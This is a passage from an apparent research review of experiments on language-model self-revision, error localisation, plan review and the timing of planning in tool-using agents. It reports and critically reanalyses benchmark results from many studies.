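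The two best Gemini results involved a small amount of outside information, because the critic's prompt contained eight worked reviews whose verdicts Bohnet and colleagues had checked against a validator. But a version without worked reviews still raised accuracy from 57.2% to 79.5% on a harder set with up to seven blocks. That version gave the model no new information, since the planning prompt already contained the rules.

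Giving the critic a procedure helped far more than simply asking it for criticism. On a validation set of 1,000 problems, first plans succeeded about 56% of the time, and the full instructions raised the success rate to 79.5%. The rate was 74.4% when the critic's prompt left out the rules, 64.0% when it also left out the three-part procedure, and 57.5% when it asked only for a step-by-step assessment of the whole plan. Most of the remaining errors under the full method were bad plans that the critic approved. It very rarely rejected good ones, a pattern that is favorable under the review formula.

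The gain required about six model calls per problem, or 14 with voting. It also depended on the model, as Gemma 2 27B did not improve on Blocksworld. Blocksworld suits this kind of review unusually well because the prompt states every rule and starting fact. An agent repairing software can't trace its plan this way before it has read the files.

### People and models under the same instructions

Tao and colleagues asked what successful revision looks like, and used people as the reference. In the first pass, an annotator answers a question. In the second, the annotator sees the question again with an earlier answer, and keeps or changes it. The earlier answer may be the annotator's own, another person's or another model's. Five language models and a pool of paid, non-expert annotators worked from the same prompts on three tasks:

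- MalAlgoQA has 709 mathematics questions. The annotator sees a chosen answer, which may be wrong, and picks which of four explanations best matches it.
- IMDb-Rating has 908 film reviews, and the annotator guesses the reviewer's score from 1 to 10.
- TISER has 250 questions about the order of events, answered in free text and graded by a language model.

The table shows the scores before and after revision. For films it gives the mean squared error, so a lower number is better.

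| | Mathematics (accuracy) | Films (error) | Order of events (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 0.750 → 0.743 | 1.764 → 1.855 | 0.456 → 0.464 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.776 → 0.775 | 2.011 → 2.242 | 0.492 → 0.484 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.829 → 0.815 | 1.594 → 2.058 | 0.536 → 0.548 |
| GPT-4o | 0.801 → 0.787 | 1.760 → 2.021 | 0.528 → 0.528 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.948 → 0.953 | 1.786 → 1.937 | 0.536 → 0.520 |
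| People, on average | 0.830 → 0.880 | 2.431 → 1.997 | 0.382 → 0.400 |

Every model got worse at rating films. People improved on all three tasks. On films, however, they started far behind, and even their revised answers were less accurate than the first answers of four of the five models. The mathematics results allow a fairer comparison, because people and Claude started almost level, and after revising, people had gained five points while Claude had lost more than one.

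A second answer can differ from the first by chance, so Tao and colleagues also compared revision with a blind retry, running each ten times. On films, revision was significantly worse for all five models. On mathematics, it made no significant difference for four of them and lowered Claude's accuracy from 82.9% to 80.9%. Tao and colleagues write that no model gained significantly anywhere, but their table shows a small gain for Claude on the order of events, where it scored 54.8% when revising and 53.0% when retrying. That difference (p = 0.002) remains significant after correction for all 15 comparisons.

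The models could detect some of their errors in mathematics, where they changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. On films the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.6. To test repair separately from detection, Tao and colleagues told each model only whether its mathematics answer was right or wrong, which is one bit of outside information per question. All five models were then more accurate than with ordinary self-revision, by 1.1 to 7.4 points.

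Much of that gain came from the models keeping their correct answers, which they did at least 97% of the time. They were less good at correcting answers they were told were wrong. Guessing at random among the three remaining options would succeed 33.3% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 chose the right answer in 41.3% of these cases, Claude in 37.2%, GPT-4o in 33.4%, and Mistral and Llama in only about 17%. Even a perfect error detector would therefore have left most of the weaker models' errors uncorrected.

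Tao and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of outside information, in line with the data-processing argument. Their human results count against that as a full explanation, because people who revised their own answers also received no new evidence, yet improved. The models mostly failed to do whatever the people did on the second pass, such as reading more carefully or catching a slip.

Part of the film result comes from asking the model whether it agrees with the earlier rating, which the prompt presents as another annotator's. When Tao and colleagues told the models to change a rating only if they could name a specific error, the models revised far less often and the revisions did less harm, though still some. The mathematics result seems less tied to older models. In an appendix, GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%, over five runs each. GPT-5-mini's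 drop is within the spread between runs, and neither model improved. All of these experiments had models reconsider a finished answer to a single question, and none gave them a plan to carry out. Apart from the two in the appendix, the models date from 2024 and early 2025.

### Locating the wrong step

A review of a whole answer can fail because the model detects a problem but can't locate it. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tried to make errors easier to locate by having the model write its reasoning as numbered steps, each containing a single observation, calculation or deduction. If a check rejects the final answer, the model identifies the first faulty step. The harness deletes that step and everything after it, and the model continues from there.

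One study tested eight open-weight models on six sets of mathematics, science and common-sense questions. The larger models usually named a step at or before the first error, as determined by a vote among three Claude models, which left an error-free beginning to continue from. Depending on the model, this happened in 36–90% of cases when the steps were numbered and 17–67% when the same reasoning was written as continuous text. Continuing from an error-free beginning produced a right answer 2.7 times as often as continuing from one that contained the error, though errors that are easy to find may also be easy to fix.

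The headline improvement of 15–31% depends on outside information, because an answer key was used to choose which solutions went back for correction. Without the key, the model had to judge its own answers. It then corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the right ones wrong. These rates would help a model that is often wrong, but by the break-even rule they would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 73%. As the loop went on, the model also increasingly failed to recognise right answers. In the fully autonomous setting, an improved version that passed each review on to the next stage matched or beat Self-Refine for all models with at least 14 billion parameters.

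Requiring a fixed format can also make reflection less effective. In *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing*, Zhou (2026) forced Qwen3-8B to write each reflection in a fixed format with one of five error labels. On 100 HotpotQA questions, accuracy was 38%, compared with 50% for free-text reflection (p = 0.059). The model's first diagnosis was a formatting error on 96 questions, and on 58 questions it repeated that diagnosis until the attempts ran out. The comparison is biased towards free text, since Zhou had chosen 55 of the questions because free-text reflection eventually solved them. Reference answers triggered the reflections in both conditions, so the experiment tests how to write a diagnosis after an outside check has found the failure.

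Numbered steps divide the reasoning into pieces the model can inspect. When an 8-billion-parameter model had to classify its mistakes using Zhou's labels, it almost always chose the most superficial category.

### Reviewing a plan before acting

Verbal review is attractive for agents because it can happen before they do anything irreversible. In *PreFlect*, by Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), an agent writes a plan, a reviewer looks for weaknesses, and the agent revises the plan before taking its first action. They tested it on GAIA, a benchmark of practical questions that require browsing the web and reading files. With GPT-4.1, the plain agent answered 46.1% of 165 questions correctly. Adding either Reflexion or Self-Refine raised this to 49.7%. PreFlect raised it to 58.2% and cost about 18% more than the plain agent.

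This agent received outside information in two ways. First, the reviewer used a list of common planning errors that Wang and colleagues had compiled by comparing successful and failed attempts at other tasks. The three errors were failing to verify every condition in the question, choosing an unsuitable tool, and reading sources superficially. Second, the agent could write a new plan during execution when the old one stopped working, and the reviewer also checked that plan, this time using the tool results.

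Removing either component eliminated most of the gain. The agent scored 50.3% without the list of errors and 51.5% without replanning, or seven and nine more questions than the plain agent answered, in what appears to be a single run of each. The version without the list is the closest to an unaided review, but it still had replanning. PreFlect therefore provides decent evidence for reviewing plans with knowledge of past failures, but very little evidence about whether a model can foresee trouble by rereading a plan.

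The paper's worked example illustrates the same point, since the useful review came after 14 steps of execution feedback. The agent had to find the meaning of a symbol on a personal website that no longer existed, and it spent those 14 steps on dead links and error pages. At step 15 it proposed to fetch an archived image of the site, and the reviewer objected that the page-reading tool can't retrieve images. The agent switched to the archived page's text and found the answer.

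PreFlect's reviewer found fault with 74% of the plans it examined. There is no record of how many of the plans it criticized would have worked, so the 74% can't be divided into correctly detected faults and false alarms.

### Training a model to review

Language models may review their own answers poorly because they have not been trained to do so. In 2024, Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train models to correct themselves, with a method called SCoRe. The model makes two attempts at a question and is rewarded for correct answers. It therefore learns from outside information during training, but revises its answers without that information afterward.

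In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) kept an outside check on both the first answer and the retry. When a validator rejects the first answer, the model writes a short reflection and tries again with the reflection in its context. If the second attempt passes, training rewards only the words of the reflection, not those of the answer. This is meant to teach the model to diagnose failures in general rather than to do the particular task.

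One test used Countdown, a task in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. Before training, Qwen-2.5-7B solved 31.7% of problems at the first attempt and 38.0% after a reflection and a second attempt. Training raised these figures to 41.6% and 50.3%. On a second task, choosing and filling in tool calls, training raised Qwen-2-7B's score from 66.4% to 72.2% at the first attempt and from 69.4% to 77.3% after a reflection and a second attempt. This put it slightly ahead of a model ten times its size that had not had this training.

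Since only failed answers go back for a second attempt, the second score can't be lower than the first, and any gain combines the effect of the reflection with that of an extra try. The rise in first-attempt accuracy is harder to attribute to these factors, because at that point the model has written no reflection and received no feedback from the validator. Bensal and colleagues suggest that learning to write useful reflections improves reasoning in general, which would make better first attempts the lasting benefit.

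A program can check a Countdown answer without an answer key by computing whether the expression equals the target. For the tool calls, the validator compared each attempt with a reference answer, which an agent would not have in actual use. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) explicitly trains models to judge solutions, to avoid needing a validator at the time of use. Even small models became much more accurate at judging their own and other models' solutions. Ordinary training on producing answers did little to improve models' ability to catch errors partway through a solution.

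### Rechecking inside reasoning models

Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, review their own work without a second prompt. They reach an answer, write something like "let me double-check", and continue reasoning. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this review. They collected 3,427 responses from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, used another model to mark every candidate answer in the responses, and compared each candidate with the one before it.

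More than 90% of the models' rechecks confirmed the previous answer, whether it was right or wrong. For most models, fewer than 2% of rechecks turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones, where rechecking would presumably help more.

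This return is low but positive, unlike most results from asking a model to reconsider a finished answer. The rechecks seldom changed anything, so they seldom did harm. Whether a confirmation counts as a failure depends partly on the definition. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which aims to suppress excessive checking, labels a recheck unsuccessful whenever the earlier result was already correct. That definition makes sense for counting wasted tokens, but it would also classify almost every passing test in a software project as a waste.

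Kang and colleagues then trained two smaller models on solutions cut off after the first, second or later candidate answer, keeping the total amount of training text the same. Models trained on solutions with six candidate answers scored about four points higher than those trained on solutions with one. As with the trained reflections, nearly all of the gain came from better first answers (3.75 points), and only 0.3 points came from better rechecking.

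However, models also do a good deal of checking before they reach a first answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) separates rechecks of a finished answer from local verification, where the model notices a possible error in the middle of its reasoning and fixes it within a few steps. Local verification was about three times as common as rechecks, with 19.1 instances per response compared with 6.1. The corrected steps were more likely to be right than the ones they replaced, and much more likely to feed into a correct final answer. Because the paper analyzes text the models had already written, it can't show what would have happened without the corrections.

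An experiment by Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, comes closer to showing that. They planted errors in a model's chain of thought and let it continue. A range of open-weight models, even some without special training for long reasoning, often recovered within the same response, either by pointing out the error or by returning to the right values without mentioning it. But a planted error is probably easier to catch than a natural one. The model might not have made that mistake itself, so it may well be able to produce the right step, whereas its own errors can come from a misunderstanding that persists when it rechecks its work.

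## Experiments on planning ahead and planning step by step

An agent that writes its whole plan before acting saves time and tokens if the plan works. If the environment differs from what the agent assumed, it has to notice and start again. Whether it is better to plan ahead or step by step therefore depends on how well models plan without acting and how often results include something the agent could not have anticipated.

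### Plans written without feedback

Formal planning problems are the best case for planning ahead. The prompt states every action, rule and starting fact, and each action has exactly one outcome, so the model could work out the result of any action without taking it. Classical planners, programs that search systematically for a valid sequence of actions, serve as a baseline.

Early language models did badly on these problems, as GPT-4's first attempts at Blocksworld and its renamed version showed. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, show that the best models no longer do. They generated 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition, so that no model could have seen the solutions in training, and checked every plan with a validation program. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks, the strongest classical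 planner solved 234, and GPT-5 performed at about the planners' level. The 11-task margin is too small to show that Gemini plans better, but Gemini has clearly caught up with specialised search programs.

Gemini scored lower when Corrêa and colleagues replaced all the meaningful names, but it remained competitive with the best planners. Other models depend on familiar names much more. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a language model planning directly solved none of the Blocksworld problems with renamed vocabulary, while a system combining Qwen3-32B with symbolic planning solved 74.0% of one renamed set and 78.7% of another.

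Strong models still struggle with harder problems. *MindTopo* (2026) tests topological reasoning and planning, which concern how things connect and enclose one another. GPT-6 Astra solved 81.87% of the easy planning episodes but only 17.73% of the hard ones. People solved 99.87% of the easy episodes.

Feedback during training can improve the plans a model later writes without feedback. In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3 4B to solve 1,000 problems in each of three domains. A validator discarded the invalid plans, and the model trained on the shortest valid plan for each problem. After five rounds, the model solved about three times as many problems in Blocksworld and in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and five times as many in Rovers, a domain about exploring Mars. Since training and scoring used the same problems,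 some of the gain may come from remembering solutions. Still, the model had to solve each problem once before it could train on the solution, and its Blocksworld plans grew from mostly 20 steps or fewer to as many as 35.

### When whole plans match step-by-step planning

Database lookups are less predictable than Blocksworld, but often predictable enough to plan ahead. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compares planning ahead with planning step by step on questions that an agent answers by querying a knowledge base or searching Wikipedia. The step-by-step agent works like ReAct. The whole-plan agent writes all the actions from the question alone. If an action fails, it writes a new plan from the question and all the actions and observations so far, which is the same history a step-by-step agent would have at that point. The model can therefore read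 the same results under both methods, but it reads them at different times.

One of their examples is "Which company has more employees: Google or the parent company of Instagram?" It takes four tool calls:

1. Look up Google.
2. Look up Instagram.
3. Go from Instagram to its parent company.
4. Compare the two numbers of employees.

The depth of a task is the length of the longest chain of calls in which each call needs the result of the one before. Here it is three, because the agent must find Instagram, then find its parent, then compare. Breadth is the total number of calls divided by the depth, which gives 4/3 here. It rises when a task has more branches that the agent can pursue independently. Tool tolerance is how well a tool handles an imprecise request. A query for "employees" fails if the field is named "employee_counts" in the knowledge base, unless the tool looks for a close match.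 A search for who owns Instagram may miss a page that says Meta acquired it.

The experiment used 2,044 knowledge-base questions and 1,000 tasks made from HotpotQA, some of which combined up to five questions. Each of four models ran three times with each method. Both methods had the same tools and the same ten solved examples, chosen for similarity to the question. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from using step-by-step planning instead of whole plans.

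| Question set | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-235B | Gemini-3-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQA Pro | +0.2 | +1.1 | +1.4 | −3.8 |
| GrailQA | +0.1 | −2.3 | +1.7 | −15.4 |
| WebQSP | −2.2 | −1.2 | +0.4 | −1.6 |
| GraphQ | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.6 | −17.2 |
| Combined HotpotQA | +3.2 | −1.2 | +9.8 | −2.6 |

Seventeen of the 20 differences are smaller than four points, and Otani and colleagues conclude that step-by-step planning has no clear advantage in accuracy. That is a fair reading of the knowledge-base results, but on HotpotQA, Qwen3 gained 9.8 points from planning step by step and GPT-4.1-mini gained 3.2. Both effects remained significant after the analysis controlled for depth and breadth. The same fact is worded in many ways on Wikipedia, so reading one result may help an agent phrase the next search, although the other two models did not benefit.

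Step-by-step planning used 1.3 to 4.7 times as many input tokens as whole-plan planning, and typically two to three times as many. Much of the difference comes from resending the tool descriptions. If these take D tokens and a task needs k calls, a step-by-step agent reads at least kD tokens of descriptions, while a whole-plan agent that replans R times reads (1 + R)D. Consistent with this, whole plans saved the most input on KQA Pro, which has 27 tools, and less on HotpotQA, which has two. Three of the four models wrote more tokens with whole plans, including Gemini, although the text of the paper describes a saving for Gemini too. Output was a tiny part of the total. On KQA Pro, GPT-4.1-mini read 43,719 tokens per question and wrote 346 with whole plans, compared with 119,431 read and 198 written step by step.

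Deeper and broader questions were harder for both methods, usually by about the same amount. This is surprising if frequent feedback is supposed to stop errors from accumulating over successive steps. Less tolerant tools did not generally favour step-by-step planning either. When Otani and colleagues turned off close matching, or limited Wikipedia searches to one document instead of ten, the tools more often returned no results. Most models lost similar amounts of accuracy with either method, but Gemini lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when planning step by step and 6.5 with whole plans. GPT-5-mini lost 6.7 points with whole plans and none when planning step by step.

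When Gemini planned step by step, it repeated an identical tool call on 29.3% of GrailQA questions and 45.5% of HotpotQA tasks, compared with 1.9% and 5.9% when it used whole plans. In one task, the agent had to find out which of two directors was also a writer and producer. After several searches about John Schlesinger failed, the step-by-step agent repeated the last one word for word. When the whole-plan agent's searches failed, it switched to the other director, Barbara Albert, and then made its search about Schlesinger more specific. Otani and colleagues suggest that writing all the remaining steps makes the model reconsider its approach, whereas choosing one action at a time makes it more likely to try the same thing again. Repeated calls don't always lead to a wrong answer, however. GPT-5-mini repeated calls on 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks when it planned step by step, but its accuracy was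 only about a point lower than with whole plans.

These results depend on failures being visible. The harness counted a call as failed when it returned no valid result, and the whole-plan agent replanned only after such a failure. A plausible but wrong number of employees for Google would not have triggered a new plan. Failures in the default setting also gave the planner useful information, because a query that matched no field returned the ten nearest candidates.

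Replanning is harder when errors are less informative. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching*, built a simulated online shop with 1,000 tools, where a wrong call returns an uninformative default response. They found that agents struggled to correct themselves from pass-or-fail feedback. The record of earlier calls helped agents choose tools and arguments but had little effect on whether they recognised that a step needed a tool.

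### Tasks that require exploration

A knowledge base has a fixed set of fields that the designer can describe in advance, but in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of elementary science experiments, the agent has to discover where things are and what its actions do. In *Beyond Entangled Planning*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared four methods on 100 ScienceWorld tasks, 100 HotpotQA questions and 120 tasks from TravelPlanner, in which the agent must plan a complete trip within a budget and other constraints. Each cell below gives the result for DeepSeek-V3.2, then GPT-4o.

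| Method | ScienceWorld reward, out of 100 | HotpotQA accuracy | Trips that met every requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 58.3 / 50.6 | 72% / 73% | 0% / 0% |
| One plan, no replanning | 39.3 / 38.8 | 55% / 61% | 0.8% / 1.7% |
| Plan-and-Act, with replanning | 45.4 / 49.7 | 57% / 48% | 0.8% / 2.5% |
| Task-decoupled planning | 56.2 / 53.2 | 73% / 69% | 0.8% / 0% |

On ScienceWorld, ReAct's reward was 19 points higher than the fixed plan's with DeepSeek and 12 points higher with GPT-4o. Replanning closed almost all of this gap with GPT-4o but only about a third of it with DeepSeek. One would expect this pattern when the agent needs information that it can get only by acting.

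On HotpotQA, ReAct beat both whole-plan methods by 12 to 25 points, which seems to contradict the near-parity that Otani and colleagues found. Much of Plan-and-Act's deficit came from running out of steps, which were limited to 30. With DeepSeek, 85% of the answers it delivered were correct, but its overall accuracy of 57% implies that it delivered only about 67 answers. ReAct delivered about 98, of which 73% were correct. The comparison therefore partly measures how quickly each method finishes. It also shows that adding a replanning loop does not guarantee near-parity.

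No method produced more than three fully acceptable plans out of 120 on TravelPlanner, which is too few to rank the methods. ReAct with DeepSeek delivered a plan for every task, but none met all the requirements. Flights, hotels and meals share one budget, so an agent can make a reasonable choice at each step and still overspend.

Li and colleagues' task-decoupled planning divides a task into subtasks and records which ones depend on which. The agent plans each subtask using only the results it needs from earlier ones, chooses its actions step by step, and replans within that subtask if something goes wrong. In one example, an agent planning a trip from Colorado Springs to two cities in Illinois finds no return flight from Peoria on the planned date, so it looks for other transport without reopening its search for hotels. The method used 70% to 82% fewer output tokens than Plan-and-Act on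 HotpotQA and ScienceWorld. On ScienceWorld it beat ReAct with GPT-4o but not with DeepSeek, so the evidence that it makes replanning more efficient is stronger than the evidence that it improves results.

### Whether agents follow the plans they write

All these comparisons assume that a plan affects what the agent does. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had a model write a plan, then passed it to an ordinary ReAct loop. A program checked whether the agent carried out every step the program could match, in the declared order, with extra actions allowed in between.

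Agents kept to their plans in only 12% to 45% of runs on household tasks, software repair and one of two web benchmarks, depending on the model, and in 42% to 68% on the other web benchmark, WebArena. They kept to longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they kept to 37–50% of plans with four or five steps and 5–21% of plans with six or seven. The exact rates are uncertain because the program that judged whether agents kept to their plans agreed only weakly with two human annotators, with kappa values of 0.31 and 0.34 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. The annotators' agreement with each other was only slightly higher, at 0.35. Departing from a plan can also be the right response to an observation, so these rates don't measure how often the agent made a mistake.

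Oota and colleagues then built harnesses that enforced four ways of planning:

- A predefined plan stays fixed once the agent starts.
- A sequential planner revises the remaining steps after each result.
- A hierarchical planner divides the task into subgoals and gives them to workers.
- A search planner writes several plans, executes each one separately, and has a judge choose the best attempt.

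The table gives success rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged over three runs.

| Method | ALFWorld | SWE-bench Verified | WebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, no plan | 44.0% | 38.4% | 45.5% |
| ReAct with a plan in its context | 48.0% | 36.0% | 47.2% |
| Predefined | 55.6% | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| Sequential | 63.3% | 39.5% | 38.9% |
| Hierarchical | 84.0% | 44.2% | 53.7% |
| Search | 91.8% | 40.0% | 58.0% |

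Putting a plan in the context made little difference to ReAct, but some of the enforced structures helped a lot. Comparing the predefined and sequential planners comes closest to isolating the effect of when the agent plans. On ALFWorld, where the agent has to look for objects, revising the plan after each step raised the scores of all three models tested by 4 to 11 points. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised DeepSeek's score by 2 points but lowered Qwen3.6-35B's by 6 and Gemma-4-26B's by 8. Frequent revision gives an agent more chances to abandon a sound plan, which may explain why these two weaker models did worse.

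Search has an advantage because it makes several attempts at each task. To control for this, Oota and colleagues ran plain ReAct three times and had the same judge choose among the results. Search remained 12 to 38 points ahead on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 points ahead on WebArena, so extra attempts explain only part of its lead. Starting from different plans probably produced more varied attempts. But the method requires a fresh environment for every plan, so it can be used in a simulator but usually not on a customer's live account.

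A related control weakened the case that each task has its own best way of planning, because most of the apparent benefit of choosing a method for each task came from having more attempts. Choosing the right method for each task in hindsight beat the best single method by up to 24 points. When the best single method got three retries, the difference shrank to between −2.5 and +2.7 points on three of the benchmarks. When the models chose methods in advance, their choices did no better than the same choices shuffled among the tasks.

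A language model rated ALFWorld plans from 0 to 3, but its ratings were poor predictors of success, and the correlation between the two never exceeded 0.18. DeepSeek's plans for the ReAct loop averaged 2.84 and led to success in 48% of tasks, while its search plans averaged 2.53 and led to success in 91%. Most ratings were near the top of the scale, which limits how high the correlation could be. Even so, the results are discouraging for selecting plans by having a model read them.

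Agents are much better at following a single, immediate instruction. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave customer-service agents pairs of plans that differed only in which of two useful records to read first. On retail tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna read record A first 90.9% of the time when the plan put A first, 0.3% when the plan put B first, and 84.9% with no plan. In a separate test, reversing the order of an account list changed which record the agents read by default, so some apparent planning decisions were just a preference for one end of the list.

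Following the plan did not reliably improve the outcome. Across 1,080 complete tasks, the success rate with a plan ranged from 19.4 points below to 8.3 points above the rate without one, depending on the model, task type and plan. None of the retail or airline differences was statistically clear.

### Learning when to plan

Language models may use explicit plans badly because they have had little practice. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *HiPER* by training small models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks. On every turn, the model explicitly decides whether to keep or switch its current subgoal, writes the subgoal, and chooses an action. It never writes the whole plan in advance.

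Their training method turns that decision into a comparison. It estimates V_high(s_t), the future reward the agent can expect if it chooses a new subgoal in state s_t, and V_low(s_t, o_{t−1}), the reward it can expect if it continues with its previous subgoal o_{t−1}. The gain from switching is the difference:

δ_t = V_high(s_t) − V_low(s_t, o_{t−1})

Training makes switching more likely when δ_t is positive and less likely when it is negative. The model learns both estimates from what happened in earlier attempts, so it learns from execution feedback when changing plans is worthwhile.

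Training also changed which prompt worked better. The table shows Qwen2.5-1.5B's success on ALFWorld with an ordinary ReAct prompt and with the subgoal prompt. PPO, GRPO and GiGPO are existing reinforcement learning methods.

| Training | ReAct prompt | Subgoal prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3% | 2.9% |
| PPO | 68.2% | 81.3% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 69.8% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 91.1% |
| HiPER | – | 95.3% |

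The subgoal prompt performed worse before training, perhaps because the small model struggled to follow the format. It performed better after PPO and GiGPO, but not after GRPO. The prompt that works best on an untrained model may therefore not be the best one once the model has trained on the task. With HiPER, the model switched subgoals often early in training and later kept each one for several steps.

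In 2025, Paglieri and colleagues studied when agents should plan in Crafter, a survival game. They found that planning before every action took a lot of computation and hurt performance on long tasks, but never planning also limited performance. They first trained models on examples that mixed planning and acting, then used reinforcement learning to refine when the models planned. The resulting agents learned from fewer attempts and achieved more complex goals.

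### Matching the timing to the task

Planning the whole task ahead works well when the agent already knows what inputs its tools accept and what kind of result each will return. Database questions usually meet this condition, and the savings grow with the number of tools. Errors must also be visible and informative enough for the agent to make a useful new plan. Step-by-step planning is better when the next action depends on something the agent has yet to discover, such as where an object is or which file contains a bug.

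The strength of the model matters too. *DisasterBench* (2026) compared 14 models and five planning methods on workflows of connected tools. The strongest models did best with methods that search through several possible plans, and Gemini reached 73.39% with one of them. Smaller models almost always did best with ReAct, which beat plain step-by-step reasoning by up to 17 points. Ministral-3B scored 3.86% with one of the search methods. The gap between strong and weak models was much larger than the gap between methods.

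A strong model may not need a separate planning stage. In *Embo-Harness* (2026), frontier models controlled a robot that handled objects. Adding a model call to divide the task into subtasks slowed the robot without improving its success. Removing old observations from the context saved time and left performance about the same, which suggests that the current view held most of what the model needed for its next move.

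Many jobs mix predictable and unpredictable parts. In software repair, the main steps are predictable (reproduce the bug, find the cause, change the code and run the tests), but the lines that will need changing are not. For such jobs, it makes sense to set the subgoals early and choose the actions within them as results arrive. The hierarchical planner in the study by Oota and colleagues works roughly this way. It was the best of their four enforced methods on SWE-bench Verified for all three models, solving 6 to 16 percentage points more of the problems than ReAct without a plan.

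## Experiments that change the source of feedback

Information theory suggests that a test result should help a model more than rereading its own answer, but not by how much. To measure the difference, researchers keep the model and the task fixed and change what the model reads before it revises.

### Thinking, sampling or testing on one budget

Li and Shi tested their own information argument on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. Each task had a fixed token budget, and they compared four ways of spending it:

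- Reasoning only: the model thinks for longer before it writes a program.
- Best-of-N sampling: the model writes several programs independently, and the task's tests pick out one that passes, if any does.
- Single-agent loop: the model writes a program, reads the test results and revises.
- Proposer–reviewer loop: a second call to the same model turns the test results into a list of defects, and the model revises from that list.

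The table shows the share of tasks solved, averaged over three runs except for reasoning, which ran once.

| Tokens per task | Reasoning only | Best-of-N | Single-agent loop | Proposer–reviewer loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60.0% | 80.0% | 57.8% | 62.2% |
| 5,000 | 73.3% | 77.8% | 93.3% | 91.1% |
| 20,000 | 73.3% | 86.7% | 97.8% | 100% |

Sampling was well ahead at the smallest budget, presumably because a loop needs room for at least one revision. At the largest budget, sampling reached only 86.7%, even though its selector never made a mistake. None of the samples contained a correct program for the remaining tasks, but the loop wrote correct programs for them after reading the test failures. Sampling with a perfect selector amounts to retrying without seeing the test results, so this comparison isolates the benefit of reading them. Several of the experiments below do not isolate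 that benefit.

But 86.7% is 13 of 15 tasks, so the loop leads by only two tasks. The low figure for reasoning also depended on how Li and Shi divided the token budget. In a single run that left more of the budget for thinking, reasoning alone solved 13 tasks with 4,137 tokens per task, and the proposer–reviewer loop solved 14 with 2,643. This one-task difference is not evidence of a ceiling on reasoning.

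The scoring also favours the loop, because the loop read the same tests that decided its score, and there were no hidden tests to catch programs that merely satisfied the visible ones. Li and Shi built 32 new tasks after settling on the method, and the loop repaired all three of the first drafts that failed. This shows that they had not merely tuned the method to the original 15 tasks, but the tests again supplied both the feedback and the score. The harness also kept the best-scoring version and left passing programs alone, so the absence of regressions is a result of the design and is not evidence about the model.

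The loop also raised Qwen3-235B from 71.1% to 93.3% and GPT-5 from 80.0% to 100% on the 15 tasks. It needed most of its tokens for writing code. With a 10,000-token budget, it solved 14 tasks when the proposer got 80% of the tokens, but only one when the reviewer got 80% and the proposer 10%, probably because the proposer could no longer finish a program.

In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared three ways for a web agent to use extra tokens. They ran Gemma 3 12B on 62 WebArena tasks, where its baseline success rate was 23.8%. In the first method, they prompted the agent to think again whenever it declared itself finished, and it could then continue acting. In the second, the agent had to think longer before each action. In the third, it sampled three, five or seven candidate actions at every step and took the most common one. Letting the agent continue acting raised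 success to at least 28%. Longer thinking levelled off at about 26%, and voting used the most tokens and produced the smallest gain.

On 62 tasks, the difference between 26% and 28% is about one task. The extra actions also came from a prompt to reconsider, so the result does not separate the effect of acting from that of thinking. In one case, the agent found an address it was supposed to change, then stopped. When prompted, it noticed that the task required a change and clicked the edit button. Its context already contained everything it needed to see the mistake, so the gain in this case came from a verbal review while the agent could still act on it.

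The timing of the review seems to have mattered. The agent changed its action about 25% of the time when it had to double-check a finished task, compared with 15% when it had to think longer before a step, and most of those changes only reordered subtasks. With too many rechecks, the agent began to replace right answers with wrong ones, which Shen and colleagues suggest is why its success fell on map tasks.

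### Faults that the feedback cannot show

Li and Shi also kept the loop the same and changed only what the reviewer read. They ran each version once on the 15 coding tasks.

| The reviewer reads | Solved by first draft | Solved after revision | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| The code | 10 | 13 | about 7,100 |
| The code and a linter's report | 11 | 13 | about 7,100 |
| The code and the failing test's output | 11 | 14 | 2,643 |

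Execution feedback finished one task ahead of critique alone, but it also started one ahead and each added three, so this comparison shows no accuracy advantage for execution. The difference in efficiency is much more convincing, as the loop with test output used little more than a third of the tokens and averaged 1.53 rounds instead of 2.07.

The linter's report added nothing to the critique, because the bugs in these tasks were logic errors that appear only at run time. This fits Li and Shi's coverage principle, which holds that feedback helps only with faults the tool providing it can detect. The principle also predicts that a linter would help with bugs visible in the source, but Li and Shi have not yet tested that.

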